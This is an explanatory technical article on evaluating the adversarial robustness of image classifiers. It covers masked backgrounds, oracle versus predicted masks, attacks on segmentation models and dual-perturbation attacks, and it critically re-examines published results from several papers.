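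Any background swap needs a comparison of this kind, because pasting alone can change the model's answer. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) compares moving a bird to the other type of background, land or water, with moving it to another scene of the same type. For three image encoders trained on captioned images, switching the background type changed the classification margin 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as switching scenes within a type. Much of the effect of a swap therefore comes from changing the scene at all, even when the type stays the same.

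### What to put in place of the background

Black is the most common fill, but it is not neutral. Preprocessing for ImageNet networks usually subtracts the training images' average colour and divides by the standard deviation. This maps the average colour to zero and, in the red channel, black to about −2.1 and white to about +2.2.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, showed that networks respond to the blanked area itself. They divided each of 10,000 ImageNet validation images into 196 patches of 16×16 pixels and blacked out increasing numbers of patches. With half the patches blacked out, a ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Even with only a quarter blacked out, the predictions that had changed had little to do with the object. Many predictions changed even when the researchers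 removed the least important patches first, so lost information cannot fully explain the changes.

They ran the same test on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches and can skip some of them. Its prediction stayed the same for much longer, and when it did change, it tended to change to a related class. The remaining patches therefore still held useful information that the ResNet-50 did not use.

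Filling with the average colour or with random colours, chosen per image or per pixel, did not solve the problem, as the results were close to those for black. Blurring the patches had a weaker effect, but people could still roughly recognise objects in fully blurred pictures, so blur does not remove the background. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 showed the same bias, as did a ResNet-50 that listed the objects in COCO photographs. When Jain and colleagues blacked out the people in 21,634 of these photographs, the second model's predictions for the other objects changed more than the transformer's did. MS-COCO-IC has similar person-shaped holes even in its ordinary crops.

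A grid of black squares resembles a crossword more than an object on a plain black background does, and the bias was weaker with very large patches. The object-only pictures of Bersch and colleagues are closer to what a masked benchmark contains. Accuracy on them was about 12 to 16 points lower than on the originals. The drop was similar whether the background was black, white or a cloudy noise pattern with the same balance of coarse and fine detail as natural photographs.

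Training on masked pictures mostly removes this penalty. In the ImageNet-9 table, the accuracy of the network trained on originals fell from 85.95% to 63.23% when the background was black, but the network trained on black backgrounds reached 84.20%. Most of the 23-point loss therefore came from the unfamiliar background. A benchmark that masks its test images should also mask its training images, with the same fill. Otherwise a defence may look bad only because its classifier was never trained on black backgrounds.

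Formby and colleagues filled the hidden areas with noise matched to each image:

fill = z · SD(x) + mean(x),

where z is random noise and SD(x) is the standard deviation of the pixel values of image x. This keeps the picture closer to what the network expects, but the average covers the whole image, including the part that the mask should hide. The noise behind a seagull may therefore be as bright as the sky was, and as blue if the builder computes the values for each colour separately. Taking the average over the whole training set avoids this.

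### What the silhouette gives away

A network trained on masked images can also learn to classify them by the shape of the mask. German traffic signs are an extreme case because the stop sign is the only octagon among them, so its outline is enough to identify it.

Xiao and colleagues blanked out objects with either a black rectangle over the whole bounding box or a black silhouette. A ResNet-50 trained and tested on the rectangle images was 54.30% accurate, and one trained and tested on the silhouette images was 70.91% accurate. Some of the difference comes from the extra background visible between the silhouette and the edge of the box. A network trained on objects against black, which had never learned from backgrounds, still classified 23.58% of the rectangle images correctly, apparently by using the size of the box.

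Shape, though a good clue in everyday vision, causes trouble in a robustness benchmark because the annotator supplies a clean outline that the attacker usually cannot change. For example, if the attacker may alter only the object's pixels, each by at most 8 levels, the boundary between a brown cow and a black fill stays where it is. A classifier that used only the silhouette would be as accurate under this attack as without it.

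To measure this leak, a builder can train the same network on the masks alone, with the object in white and everything else in black, and compare its accuracy with that of always predicting the most common class, which is 21.6% on MS-COCO-IC. If the masks alone gave 45%, a classifier could reach a robust accuracy of 45% without using any of the object's pixels. A simpler classifier that receives only the mask's area, height and width would show how much of that accuracy comes from size and proportions. Square crops hide an object's true size but keep its proportions, so a bottle still appears tall and narrow.

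High accuracy from masks alone shows that the clue exists, but not that a given classifier uses it. For that, the builder can swap masks between pictures. The borrowed mask should have the same area as the original one, so that the same number of pixels stays visible, and it should sit in the same place. A hypothetical result might look like this:

| Mask applied to the picture | Clean accuracy |
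|---|---|
| Its own | 70% |
| From another picture of the same class | 60% |
| From a picture of another class | 45% |

The first 10 points are lost because a borrowed mask cuts off parts of the object and lets in some background. The other 15 suggest that the classifier relies on the outline, but some of them may be lost because an umbrella-shaped mask fits a car less well than another car's mask does. It helps to count how often the classifier answers "umbrella" when it sees part of a car through an umbrella-shaped mask.

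### When the label chooses the object

If a photograph labelled "dog" shows a dog beside a car, even a classifier that recognises both perfectly has no way to determine which one the label refers to, so it might be right only half the time on many such pictures. Once the builder blacks out everything except the dog, the same classifier is right every time. Its accuracy doubles because the label is no longer ambiguous, even though its ability to recognise objects hasn't changed. Masking also makes an attack harder by removing the car, which was the easiest wrong answer to induce.

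How easily this happens depends on the source of the mask:

| Mask source | What decides which object to keep |
|---|---|
| COCO or ImageNet-S outline | The label, if the builder looks up the outline for the true class |
| GrabCut from an ImageNet box | The label, because annotators drew the box around the named object |
| Mask R-CNN | The label, if the builder keeps the detection of the true class; otherwise the confidence score |
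| Segment Anything | Whoever supplies the point or box |
| Graph cut from the centre | Position in the picture |
| DeepGaze II | Predicted gaze |

MS-COCO-IC uses the label to choose the object for both the ordinary and the masked crops, so comparing the two versions is fairer than comparing masked crops with whole photographs.

Swapping masks also exposes this leak. In the photograph of the dog and the car, the builder can keep a part of the car with the same area as the dog and leave the label unchanged. If the classifier then predicts "car", the choice of mask has determined the prediction. To measure how much the leak adds to a benchmark's score, the builder can make a second set of masks with a rule that ignores the label, such as keeping the largest object a detector finds, and use the same detector's outlines for both sets. The difference in accuracy between the two sets, on pictures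 where the detector finds the labelled object, is the amount added by using the label to choose masks.

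## Testing classifiers that see only the foreground

The idea of blanking the background to gain robustness came from trying to explain a result on MNIST, a set of 28×28-pixel images of white handwritten digits on black. Rounding every pixel to pure black or pure white makes an ordinary network very robust on MNIST without adversarial training, but it does little for CIFAR-10. Vaishnavi and colleagues suggested that rounding works because it removes the faint changes an attack makes to the area around the digit, restoring the exact black the network was trained on. If this is why rounding works, removing the background should also help with photographs. Results on MNIST can't show whether the explanation is right, because rounding also erases most changes to the digit.

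### Results with and without a background

They tested the idea with VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, on their ten-class COCO set MS-COCO-IC and on 43 classes of German traffic signs. For each dataset, they trained two networks on ordinary images and two on images with a black background. In each pair, one network had standard training and the other had adversarial training. The attack was ten-step PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The success rates in the last column are calculated from the two accuracies.

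| Dataset | Training | Background | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO-IC | Ordinary | Kept | 79.46% | 2.28% | 97.1% |
| MS-COCO-IC | Ordinary | Black | 81.64% | 3.01% | 96.3% |
| MS-COCO-IC | Adversarial | Kept | 61.51% | 30.80% | 49.9% |
| MS-COCO-IC | Adversarial | Black | 72.92% | 53.62% | 26.5% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | Kept | 98.04% | 18.69% | 80.9% |
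| Traffic signs | Ordinary | Black | 98.04% | 38.38% | 60.9% |
| Traffic signs | Adversarial | Kept | 89.54% | 55.25% | 38.3% |
| Traffic signs | Adversarial | Black | 91.20% | 64.57% | 29.2% |

On MS-COCO-IC, blanking the background barely helped the network with ordinary training, but it raised the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained one by 22.8 points. The test set has more than 51,000 crops, so chance in the choice of test images can't explain a gap this large. Higher clean accuracy accounts for 5.7 points of the gain, since robust accuracy would have risen only to 36.5% if the attack had still broken 49.9% of the correct answers. The other 17.1 points come from a lower attack success rate.

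The paper's table is a better source for these results than its conclusion. The conclusion gives the gains from masks under adversarial training as 21.8% and 1.7%, but the table gives 22.82 points for MS-COCO-IC and 9.32 for traffic signs. The 1.7% is probably a mistake, since it matches the gain in clean accuracy on traffic signs.

The attacker could change every pixel when attacking the networks trained on ordinary images, but only the foreground when attacking the masked ones. The foreground is about 56% of the pixels in MS-COCO-IC and 25% in the traffic signs. The COCO masks were oracle masks, so no attack could change them.

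### Why fewer pixels can be enough

Limiting the attacker to part of the image can raise robust accuracy even if the background has no effect on what the network learns. Let A be the set of pixel values that the attacker may change, and let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to value i. For small changes,

L(x + δ) − L(x) ≈ Σ gᵢδᵢ ≤ ε · Σ |gᵢ|,

where both sums run over the values in A. The attacker reaches the limit on the right by moving each value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Every term |gᵢ| is zero or positive, so taking pixels out of A can only make the total smaller.

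Suppose a 32×32 image has an average |gᵢ| of 0.01, and the network changes its answer when the loss rises by 0.7. With ε = 8/255, an attacker who can change all 3,072 values can raise the loss by about 0.96, so the attack succeeds. If the attacker can change only the foreground, which contains 56% of the values, and the gradient is spread evenly, the maximum increase is 0.54 and the attack fails. But if the foreground holds 80% of the total gradient, the maximum is 0.77 and the attack succeeds. The outcome depends on the foreground's share of the gradient, which may be quite different from its share of the pixels.

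The formula is an approximation because the gradient changes as the image changes. But restricting the attacker to the foreground can never lower a fixed network's true robust accuracy on the same images, since an attacker who can change the whole image can also make any change confined to the foreground.

If the gradient is spread evenly, changing 56% of the pixels by up to 8/255 has the same first-order effect as changing all of them by up to 4.5/255. Lowering the attack budget from 8/255 to 4/255 raised the robust accuracy of Singh and colleagues' ImageNet network by slightly more than the whole gain on MS-COCO-IC. Restricting the attacker this much could therefore plausibly have produced that gain, though the comparison doesn't prove it did, because it involves a different network and different images.

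A weaker attack during training could also explain much of the rise in clean accuracy. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 18.0 points on ordinary crops but by only 8.7 on masked ones. The training attack was probably also confined to the foreground, which would have made the masked network's task easier to learn.

The same reasoning explains the tiny gain with ordinary training. An attack at 8/255 can raise an undefended network's loss far more than needed to cause a misclassification. If it could achieve 20 times the necessary increase using the whole image, it could still achieve about 11 times using 56% of the image.

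Vaishnavi and colleagues cite the theory of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, in which the effect of an ℓ∞ attack grows with the square root of the number of input values. Keeping 56% of the values would then reduce the effect to √0.56, or 75%, instead of the 56% calculated above. The figures differ because the theory compares networks built for inputs of different sizes, with weights scaled to match, while the calculation above keeps the network fixed and restricts only the attacker. The masked VGG-19 fits neither case exactly, since it has as many inputs as before but different weights.

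The number of pixels open to attack also doesn't explain the traffic-sign results. The attacker could change only a quarter of the pixels, yet under adversarial training the masks added 9.3 points of robust accuracy, less than half the gain on MS-COCO-IC. The gradient may already have been concentrated on the signs, and the improvised masks may have cut off parts of some signs. There was also less room for improvement, because the network without masks already had a robust accuracy of 55.25%.

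### Five ways to run the test

In the MS-COCO-IC test that gave 53.62%, unlike the one that gave 30.80%, the images had no backgrounds and the attacker had no access to the background pixels. Separating the effects of these two changes requires more tests, and a third effect appears when a model has to produce the mask.

| Test condition | What the classifier receives | What the attacker may change | Robust accuracy on MS-COCO-IC |
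|---|---|---|---|
| Full image, free attacker | The whole crop | Every pixel | 30.80% |
| Full image, foreground attacker | The whole crop | Only the object | Not run |
| Masked image, free attacker | The object on black | Every pixel, including the black ones | Not run |
| Masked image, foreground attacker | The object on black | Only the object | 53.62% |
| End-to-end attack | The object on black, with a mask computed from the attacked image | Every pixel, before masking | Not run |

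Attacking only the foreground of the full image would show how much of the 22.8-point difference comes from restricting the attacker. The builder can rerun PGD, with the background held fixed, on the adversarially trained network that scored 30.80%. If robust accuracy rose to 50%, protecting the background pixels could account for 19.2 points and removing the background's content for the other 3.6. If it rose only to 35%, the split would be 4.2 and 18.6.

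Attacking the masked image everywhere tests the opposite case, in which the background holds no information but the attacker can still alter it. Comparing the resulting accuracy with 30.80% shows the effect of blanking when the attacker can alter the whole image in both cases. The two estimates of this effect may differ, because blanking may help more against one attacker than the other. Publishing all four accuracies is therefore better than publishing a single split.

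Each network should also train against the attacker it will face in the test. A network trained only on perfectly black backgrounds may fail badly when an attacker adds a faint pattern to them, simply because it has never had to ignore one. If the attacker can change any pixel of the masked image, the builder should therefore train another network against attacks on all pixels. If the attacker can change only the foreground of the full image, it is worth testing both the existing network and one retrained against this restricted attack. Testing the existing network isolates the effect of the restriction at test time, while testing the retrained one also includes its effect on training.

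Restricting the attacker to the foreground was reasonable because a perfect mask applied after the attack erases every change to the background. An attacker therefore gains nothing by altering the whole photograph. An unrestricted attack on the masked image would require access to the image after masking, which few real attackers have, so testing it is useful mainly for diagnosis.

The end-to-end attack is the one that matters for a deployed system. The mask model processes the attacked image, so the attacker can make it cut off the object or let in the background. The builder should first measure clean accuracy with predicted masks, because imperfect masks will cause some errors even without an attack. Any further loss under attack then comes from changes to the object, the mask or both.

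An end-to-end attack can easily make a classifier seem more robust than it is, because most pipelines round the mask to zeros and ones, and rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. An attack that relies on gradients may therefore fail to exploit the mask model at all, leaving accuracy unchanged.

Borji (2020), in *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, found a similar problem with edges instead of masks. He trained a classifier on edge maps produced by a neural network, and attacks through both networks at 8/255 fooled it completely on a ten-class ImageNet subset. Another classifier, which used edges from the Canny algorithm, largely withstood the same attacked images. On MNIST, he also trained a network to imitate Canny, and attacks through that network also had little success against the real algorithm. Borji attributes this to Canny's binary output, which marks each pixel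 as either edge or not. An attack designed for Canny itself might do better than these transferred attacks, but he leaves that to future work.

### Borji's experiment on COCO

In his later study of object classification, Borji added the missing test of masked images against an unrestricted attacker. He used only 100 images from each of the ten MS-COCO-IC classes, 70 for training and 30 for testing. He fine-tuned three ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 networks for ten epochs, each on a different version of the 700 training images.

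| Version | Share of the full image | Clean accuracy on 300 test images |
|---|---|---|
| Full image | 100% | 66.9% |
| Bounding box | 32.7% | 78% |
| Object on black | about 19% | 80.3% |

Most of the gain in clean accuracy came from cropping. Cropping the full image to the box added about 33 correct answers, and blanking the background inside the box added seven more. With 300 test images, a difference of seven could easily be chance. Borji also tuned the training settings for the best test accuracy in each case, which probably makes all three accuracies somewhat too high.

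He attacked the networks with FGSM and five-step PGD, and plotted robust accuracy as curves. The network for masked objects was more robust than the other two under both attacks, and its advantage grew with the perturbation budget. In this comparison the attacker could change every pixel of every version, including the black ones, which suggests that fewer attackable pixels are not the whole explanation. Comparing boxes with masked objects therefore comes close to isolating the effect of blanking the background. The networks for boxes and masked objects also had similar clean accuracies, which can't explain much of the difference in robustness. The clean silhouette that a black fill adds may explain some of it. The full-image network is harder to compare because its clean accuracy was more than ten points lower.

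Robust accuracy rose again when Borji removed the adversarial changes that fell on the background. For FGSM, this is the same as attacking only the foreground, because the attack takes a single step and the change to each pixel does not depend on changes to the others. With PGD, every gradient after the first depends on earlier changes to the whole image. If the background changes are erased only at the end, the changes left on the object were computed for an image that still included them. A foreground attack should restore the background after every step. Borji writes that he "masked the perturbations that fall on the background", which could describe either procedure, so his PGD result may overstate the gain in robust accuracy.

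Masks clearly helped his networks, which had only ordinary training, but added just 0.7 points to the undefended VGG-19 on MS-COCO-IC. The strength of the attack is a likely reason. Ten PGD steps at 8/255 left the VGG-19 with almost no correct answers with or without masks, so any difference would be small. Single-step attacks, five-step attacks and smaller budgets leave more room for a difference. Masks may delay an undefended network's failure as attacks get stronger, without preventing it. The two experiments also differ in resolution and pretraining, and the curves are less precise with 300 test images.

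### Are oracle masks an upper bound?

Vaishnavi and colleagues describe their result as an upper bound on how much masks can improve robustness, "assuming foreground attention masks can be robustly found". Borji also calls his results an upper bound. In the edge study, he says the same of a test on MNIST and a similar set of clothing pictures, where removing a noisy background made networks much more robust to FGSM.

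The bound is intuitive, since a classifier is unlikely to do better with a model's outline of the object than with a person's. Under the stated assumption, though, the true robust accuracies of the pipeline and the oracle test would be equal. If the mask model returned the human outline for every attacked version of an image, the classifier would receive exactly the same inputs as in the oracle test, so an end-to-end attack would have the same effect as a foreground attack.

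Without that assumption, there is no guarantee in either direction. People draw outlines to show where an object is, not to make it easy to classify. A predicted mask that leaves some water around a boat may give the classifier a clue, and some of these clues may survive an attack. A mask model trained to recognise cows and cars can also reveal the class through the shape of its mask, or by finding nothing. It then acts as a second classifier, which may improve accuracy if the two fail on different images.

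The bound also applies only to the classifier that produced it. Another network, or the same one adversarially trained for longer, might gain more than 22.8 points from the same masks. An attack stronger than ten-step PGD might lower the masked and unmasked results by different amounts, which could raise or lower the gain.

A system with predicted masks will probably do worse than one with oracle masks, because the attacker can target the mask as well as the classifier. If an attack empties the mask, the classifier receives the same black square for every image and always gives the same answer. On MS-COCO-IC that answer would be right for at most 21.6% of the images, the share of chairs. An oracle result is therefore better described as a likely overestimate than as an upper bound.

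Vaishnavi and colleagues see some hope in earlier work that used statistical tests to detect attacks on segmentation models. Detection would let a system reject an image instead of relying on a bad mask. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) accept that detectors are useful but do not consider them a firm defence, because an attacker can build an image that fools both the segmentation model and the detector.

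### UnMask's part detector

UnMask, a defence by Freitas and colleagues, finds its masks in the attacked image, as a deployed system would have to. An ordinary classifier first assigns a label. A Mask R-CNN trained on outlines of object parts drawn by people then detects parts such as wheels, wings and beaks in that image. UnMask compares the detected parts with those expected for the label, dividing the number in both sets by the number in either. If the result is too low, it discards the label and chooses the class whose parts match best. For example, if an attacked bicycle is labelled "bird" but the detector finds a wheel, a frame and pedals, the overlap with a bird's parts is zero and UnMask changes the label to "bicycle".

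UnMask was 31 points more accurate than adversarial training, averaged over eight attack settings, four class sets and two networks. The results behind this average vary widely. The table shows some of them for the ResNet-50, averaged over the four class sets. Attack budgets are ℓ∞ unless marked otherwise.

| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | UnMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 94% | 93% |
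| PGD, ℓ2 budget of about 1.2 | 3% | 80% | 90% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 24% | 60% | 82% |
| PGD, 16/255 | 18% | 39% | 67% |
| PGD with momentum, 8/255 | 0% | 15% | 78% |
| PGD with momentum, 16/255 | 0% | 1% | 62% |

UnMask's lead ranges from about 10 points to more than 60, so the 31-point average depends largely on the choice of attacks. A bigger problem is that the grey-box attacker of Freitas and colleagues doesn't know about the part detector, so the attacker targets only the classifier, and any damage to the detector is incidental. Adversarial training has no such hidden component, and its accuracy of 1% in the last row suggests that the attacker used the trained network's own gradients. The network of Mądry and colleagues did 18 points better against black-box attacks than against white-box attacks, and part of UnMask's lead may have a similar explanation.

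The adversarially trained networks also trained at a budget of only 4/255, although the ℓ∞ tests used 8/255 and 16/255. Freitas and colleagues chose 4/255 because, of the six budgets from 1/255 to 16/255 that they tried on validation images, it gave the best results against most of the attacks, including the ℓ2 ones. But a single network then had to handle every kind of attack, and the ℓ∞ tests used perturbations two or four times as large as those in its training. Training a separate network for each test budget would be a stronger baseline.

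Plain PGD also seems to have been weak. At 8/255, it left the undefended ResNet-50 with 24% accuracy, while the momentum version reduced its accuracy to zero. In tests by Pestana and colleagues, PGD reduced the accuracy of undefended networks to zero on ordinary images with less than a third of that perturbation budget. A weak attack makes every defence look better, so the momentum results are better evidence about adversarial training. They are less useful for judging UnMask, because the stronger attack on the classifier still doesn't target the part detector.

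Freitas and colleagues argue that changing all the parts of an object is much harder for an attacker than changing one label. This may be true of their detector, but testing it requires attacking the whole pipeline. There is reason to doubt it, because a single perturbation can change the labels a segmentation model gives to nearly all pixels.

### How attacks degrade segmentation models

Halmosi and colleagues ran ten attacks on each image, with a perturbation bound of 8/255, and kept the most damaging result. Ordinary segmentation networks labelled about 92% to 93% of pixels correctly before the attacks and 0.00% after them. Networks trained on batches of half clean and half attacked images labelled no more than about 0.5% correctly after the attacks, although earlier papers had reported that such training made networks robust.

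Training only on attacked images appeared to help more, but most of the pixels that the four networks trained this way labelled correctly were background. On PASCAL VOC, they labelled 39% to 48% of all pixels correctly under attack. On object pixels alone, their accuracy was 8% to 9% under attack and about 40% without one. Overall pixel accuracy is therefore a poor guide for benchmark builders who need foreground masks. Small objects were often easier to attack than large ones, so a benchmark that includes distant or tiny objects may lose more of its masks.

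*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a much larger comparison, supports the same conclusion. It covers 76 trained segmentation models, and 20-step attacks at 8/255 made almost all of them fail completely, so this budget was useless for ranking them. Some large models kept part of their accuracy under ℓ2 attacks.

Segment Anything models are a more likely choice for a new benchmark, and they seem more robust in some tests. In *Robust SAM*, Long, Xu and colleagues (2025) attacked the first two generations of these models on photographs from COCO and other datasets. They ran tests with the object marked by a point and by a box, and in both cases counted an attack as successful if the new mask had an IoU below 0.5 with the model's original mask.

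| Attack success rate on COCO | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment Anything | 5.7% | 15.7% | 60.2% |
| Segment Anything 2 | 1.9% | 8.5% | 32.8% |

These rates come from the strongest of the three attacks compared. An attack could remove 40% of an object and still count as a failure, so even when the success rate is below 10%, the other masks may be damaged. Mean IoU, the average overlap with the human outlines, shows more of the damage. For the first model on COCO, it was 78.8% with boxes and 38.1% with points on clean images, and 5.9% on attacked images at 16/255.

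Long and colleagues also adapted 512 of the model's parameters to make it more robust. Mean IoU rose to 29.6% on the attacked COCO images but fell from 78.8% to 64.2% on clean images with boxes. They appear to have tested the adapted model on attacked images prepared in advance, so attacking the adapted model directly might bring mean IoU on attacked images below 29.6%.

Segment Anything 3 takes a word or phrase such as "dog", decides whether the image contains one, and outlines every instance. Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, tested it with a single perturbation that they added unchanged to every image. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards finding the right objects with accurate outlines. Averaged over five datasets, it changed as follows:

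| Budget | Average precision of the masks |
|---|---|
| No attack | 59.43 |
| 4/255 | 56.73 |
| 8/255 | 18.73 |
| 16/255 | 5.81 |

The sharp drop between 4/255 and 8/255 matters because these are the usual budgets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The small loss at 4/255 is not much reassurance, because an attacker who designs a new perturbation for each image has more freedom and can do at least as much damage as one who must use the same perturbation for all of them. The perturbation made for Segment Anything 3 also worked on version 3.1 without any adjustment, reducing its average precision from 45.75 to 13.66.

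Wang and colleagues tried several defences. Combining results from several wordings of the prompt reduced average precision on clean images to 16.55, which makes the masks nearly useless even without an attack. Retraining the last part of the model preserved the clean score, but the model reached only 20.84 under the original perturbation and 32.28 under a new one made for it. An attacker who knows the retrained model could still use the original perturbation, so the model's worst-case score is at most 20.84.

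If a model can output "no dog here", its builder must also decide what the pipeline does when there is no mask. If it falls back on the unmasked image, an attacker who suppresses the mask can again use all the background pixels that masking was meant to remove.

A rough calculation gives the effect of these failures on the MS-COCO-IC gain. If an attack ruins the masks of a share q of the images, and the classifier gets all of those wrong but does as well as before on the rest, its robust accuracy is (1 − q) × 53.62%. With q at 15.7%, the figure Long and colleagues measured for the first Segment Anything model at 8/255, robust accuracy is 45.2%. It falls to the unmasked network's 30.80% when q reaches 43%. An end-to-end attack could lower accuracy further than the 15.7% figure implies, because it would have to defeat only the one kind of prompt that the pipeline uses. It could also cause a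 wrong answer while the IoU stays above 0.5, by combining a slightly displaced mask with changes to the object.

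## Giving foreground and background different budgets

Vaishnavi and colleagues used masks to remove the background from the classifier's input. In the studies below, the classifier sees the whole image, and the mask only determines how much the attacker may change each pixel. The classifier needs no mask at test time, so an attacker can't defeat it by fooling a model that predicts masks. But the benchmark builder has to justify two perturbation budgets instead of one.

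### Attacking only the background

The simplest version sets the foreground budget to zero. Rothberg, Chen and colleagues (2019) did this in *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification*, attacking Inception-v3, a large ImageNet network, on nine 300×300-pixel photographs. Another network proposed a box around each object, and they ran PGD on the pixels outside the box.

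Before the attack, Inception-v3 classified eight of the nine photographs correctly and labelled the other, a kite, as an umbrella. After the attack, the correct class was not in the network's top ten predictions for any photograph, and its average probability fell from 0.71 to 0.0002. The attack changed 49% of the pixels on average, but only 15.5% in a photograph of a hammer.

Nine photographs are enough to show that such attacks are possible, but too few to show how often they work. An attack that succeeds on 70% of images would succeed on eight out of eight about 6% of the time. Rothberg and colleagues call the changes imperceptible but give no ε for this test.

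They also ran the background attack on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, with a budget of 0.3 per value and the middle of each picture left untouched. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as they usually do, 0.3 is about 77/255, nearly ten times the usual budget for CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell from 99.19% to 0.08% on MNIST and from 95.17% to 59.26% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figures warrant some caution, because a clean accuracy of 95% is surprisingly high for a network with only two convolutional layers.

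The more useful part of the study compares three networks for each dataset: one trained on unaltered images, one on attacks that changed every pixel, and one on attacks that changed only the background. The table gives their loss, where lower is better. A network that gave all ten classes equal probability would have a loss of 2.30.

| Dataset | Training images | Loss, no attack | Loss, every pixel attacked | Loss, background attacked |
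|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Unaltered | 0.041 | 68.19 | 61.80 |
| MNIST | Every pixel attacked | 0.058 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| MNIST | Background attacked | 0.040 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Unaltered | 0.214 | 54.00 | 2.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | Every pixel attacked | 0.405 | 2.34 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | Background attacked | 0.211 | 45.37 | 0.23 |

Against the background attack, training on attacks that changed every pixel worked about as well as training on background attacks. It reduced the loss about nine tenths as much on CIFAR-10 and slightly more on MNIST. However, it led to a higher loss on clean images, almost double on CIFAR-10. Training on background attacks avoided this increase, but on CIFAR-10 it gave little protection against an attack on the whole picture (a loss of 45.37, compared with 54.00 without adversarial training).

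At the same budget per pixel, the background attack raised the undefended CIFAR-10 network's loss far less than the attack on every pixel did. *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space* (2021) found a similar difference with attacks that changed only one, three or five pixels. Attacks confined to the background succeeded much less often than attacks on the object or the whole image. Attacking the background therefore seems less effective when budgets are equal, so if an attack does great damage through the background, much of that damage is probably due to a larger budget there.

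*Attack Anything* (2024) also leaves the object unchanged, but looks for background perturbations that work across different objects, models and tasks. This suits an attacker who can change an object's surroundings but not the object itself. In a benchmark, it is a less demanding test than an attack computed separately for each image.

### How the dual-perturbation attack works

Tong and colleagues let the attacker change both regions, with a larger budget for the background. Their dual-perturbation attack looks for the change δ that solves

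maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) + λ · S(x + δ)

subject to ‖δ ∘ F‖ ≤ ε_F and ‖δ ∘ B‖ ≤ ε_B.

The mask F is 1 on the foreground and 0 elsewhere, and B is the reverse. The symbol ∘ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so δ ∘ F is the part of the change that falls on the foreground. L is the classifier's loss, as in ordinary PGD.

The salience term S is a score from DeepGaze II, the gaze-prediction model that also supplied the masks for STL-10 and ImageNet-10. S is higher when the model predicts that the background will attract less attention. The weight λ determines how much the attack favours changes that raise S over changes that only raise the loss. With λ = 0, only the two budgets limit the attack.

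The algorithm is a modified PGD:

1. Start with a random change that respects both budgets.
2. Split the change into a foreground part and a background part.
3. Move each part in the direction that increases the objective, using a separate step size for each, and return it to its own budget if it has gone too far.
4. Merge the two parts, compute a new gradient from the combined image, and go back to step 2.

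Suppose the ℓ∞ budgets are 4/255 for the foreground and 20/255 for the background. A foreground value of 100 can then end up anywhere from 96 to 104, and a background value of 100 anywhere from 80 to 120.

Setting ε_F to zero gives a background-only attack, and setting ε_B to zero gives a foreground-only attack. Under ℓ∞, equal budgets give ordinary PGD. Under ℓ2, equal budgets allow a larger total perturbation than ordinary PGD, because each region has its own limit. If both budgets are 2, the total perturbation can have an ℓ2 norm of up to √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8.

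When ε_B is at least ε_F, the dual attacker can make any change that an ordinary attacker with budget ε_F can, so true robust accuracy cannot be higher under the dual attack than under the ordinary one. The attacker's extra freedom alone is likely to cause some drop, and more freedom can cause a larger one.

### Results on the three datasets

Tong and colleagues compared two adversarially trained networks in each setting. They trained the baseline on ordinary PGD attacks with budget ε_F over the whole image, and the other network, AT-Dual, on dual-perturbation attacks with λ = 0. The table gives robust accuracy against an attacker who knows the network's weights. The PGD columns also use ε_F as the budget for the whole image.

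| Dataset and norm | ε_F | ε_B | Baseline, dual attack | AT-Dual, dual attack | Baseline, PGD | AT-Dual, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10, ℓ2 | 2 | 20 | 9% | 47% | 76% | 75% |
| STL-10, ℓ2 | 1 | 5 | 10% | 33% | 53% | 56% |
| Segment-6, ℓ2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 10.8% | 37.8% | 57.3% | 61.9% |
| ImageNet-10, ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 20/255 | 36% | 61% | 60% | 69% |
| STL-10, ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 20/255 | 31% | 46% | 53% | 55% |
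| Segment-6, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 40/255 | 8.5% | 36.1% | 45.6% | 49.6% |

The paper's main text reports the ImageNet-10 results for ℓ2, where the baseline fell below 10% and AT-Dual did better by up to 40 points. At the budgets in the table, the gap is 38 points, the largest of the six. It comes from the only setting where the background budget was ten times the foreground budget. In the other five settings, the background budget was five times as large, and AT-Dual led by 15 to 28 points. Even the smallest lead, on STL-10, is probably too large to be chance, although the STL-10 and ImageNet-10 test sets had only 100 images each.

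Tong and colleagues give no argument for a ratio of five or ten. Another version of their paper uses a ratio of 15 for ℓ2 attacks on ImageNet-10 and on a seven-class subset of STL-10. A benchmark builder can make the baseline look worse by raising the ratio, without changing the network.

The low scores also depend on which model the attacker can use to compute the attack. On ImageNet-10, the researchers computed the dual attack, with a background budget of 20, on an undefended network and transferred it to the ℓ2 baseline, which still labelled 93% of the images correctly. The baseline's accuracy was 48% when they computed the attack on AT-Dual and 9% when they computed it on the baseline itself.

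AT-Dual seems to have gained robustness but lost clean accuracy. Attacks transferred from an undefended network rarely fool an adversarially trained one, so accuracy under them should be close to clean accuracy. Under transferred ℓ2 PGD, accuracy was 94% for the baseline and 87% for AT-Dual on ImageNet-10, 86% and 75% on STL-10, and 79.4% and 70.7% on Segment-6. AT-Dual therefore probably lowered clean accuracy by about 7 to 11 points. Tong and colleagues describe the loss as relatively small, which is fair compared with a gain of 38 points under the dual attack but less so for a user who mostly expects unaltered images.

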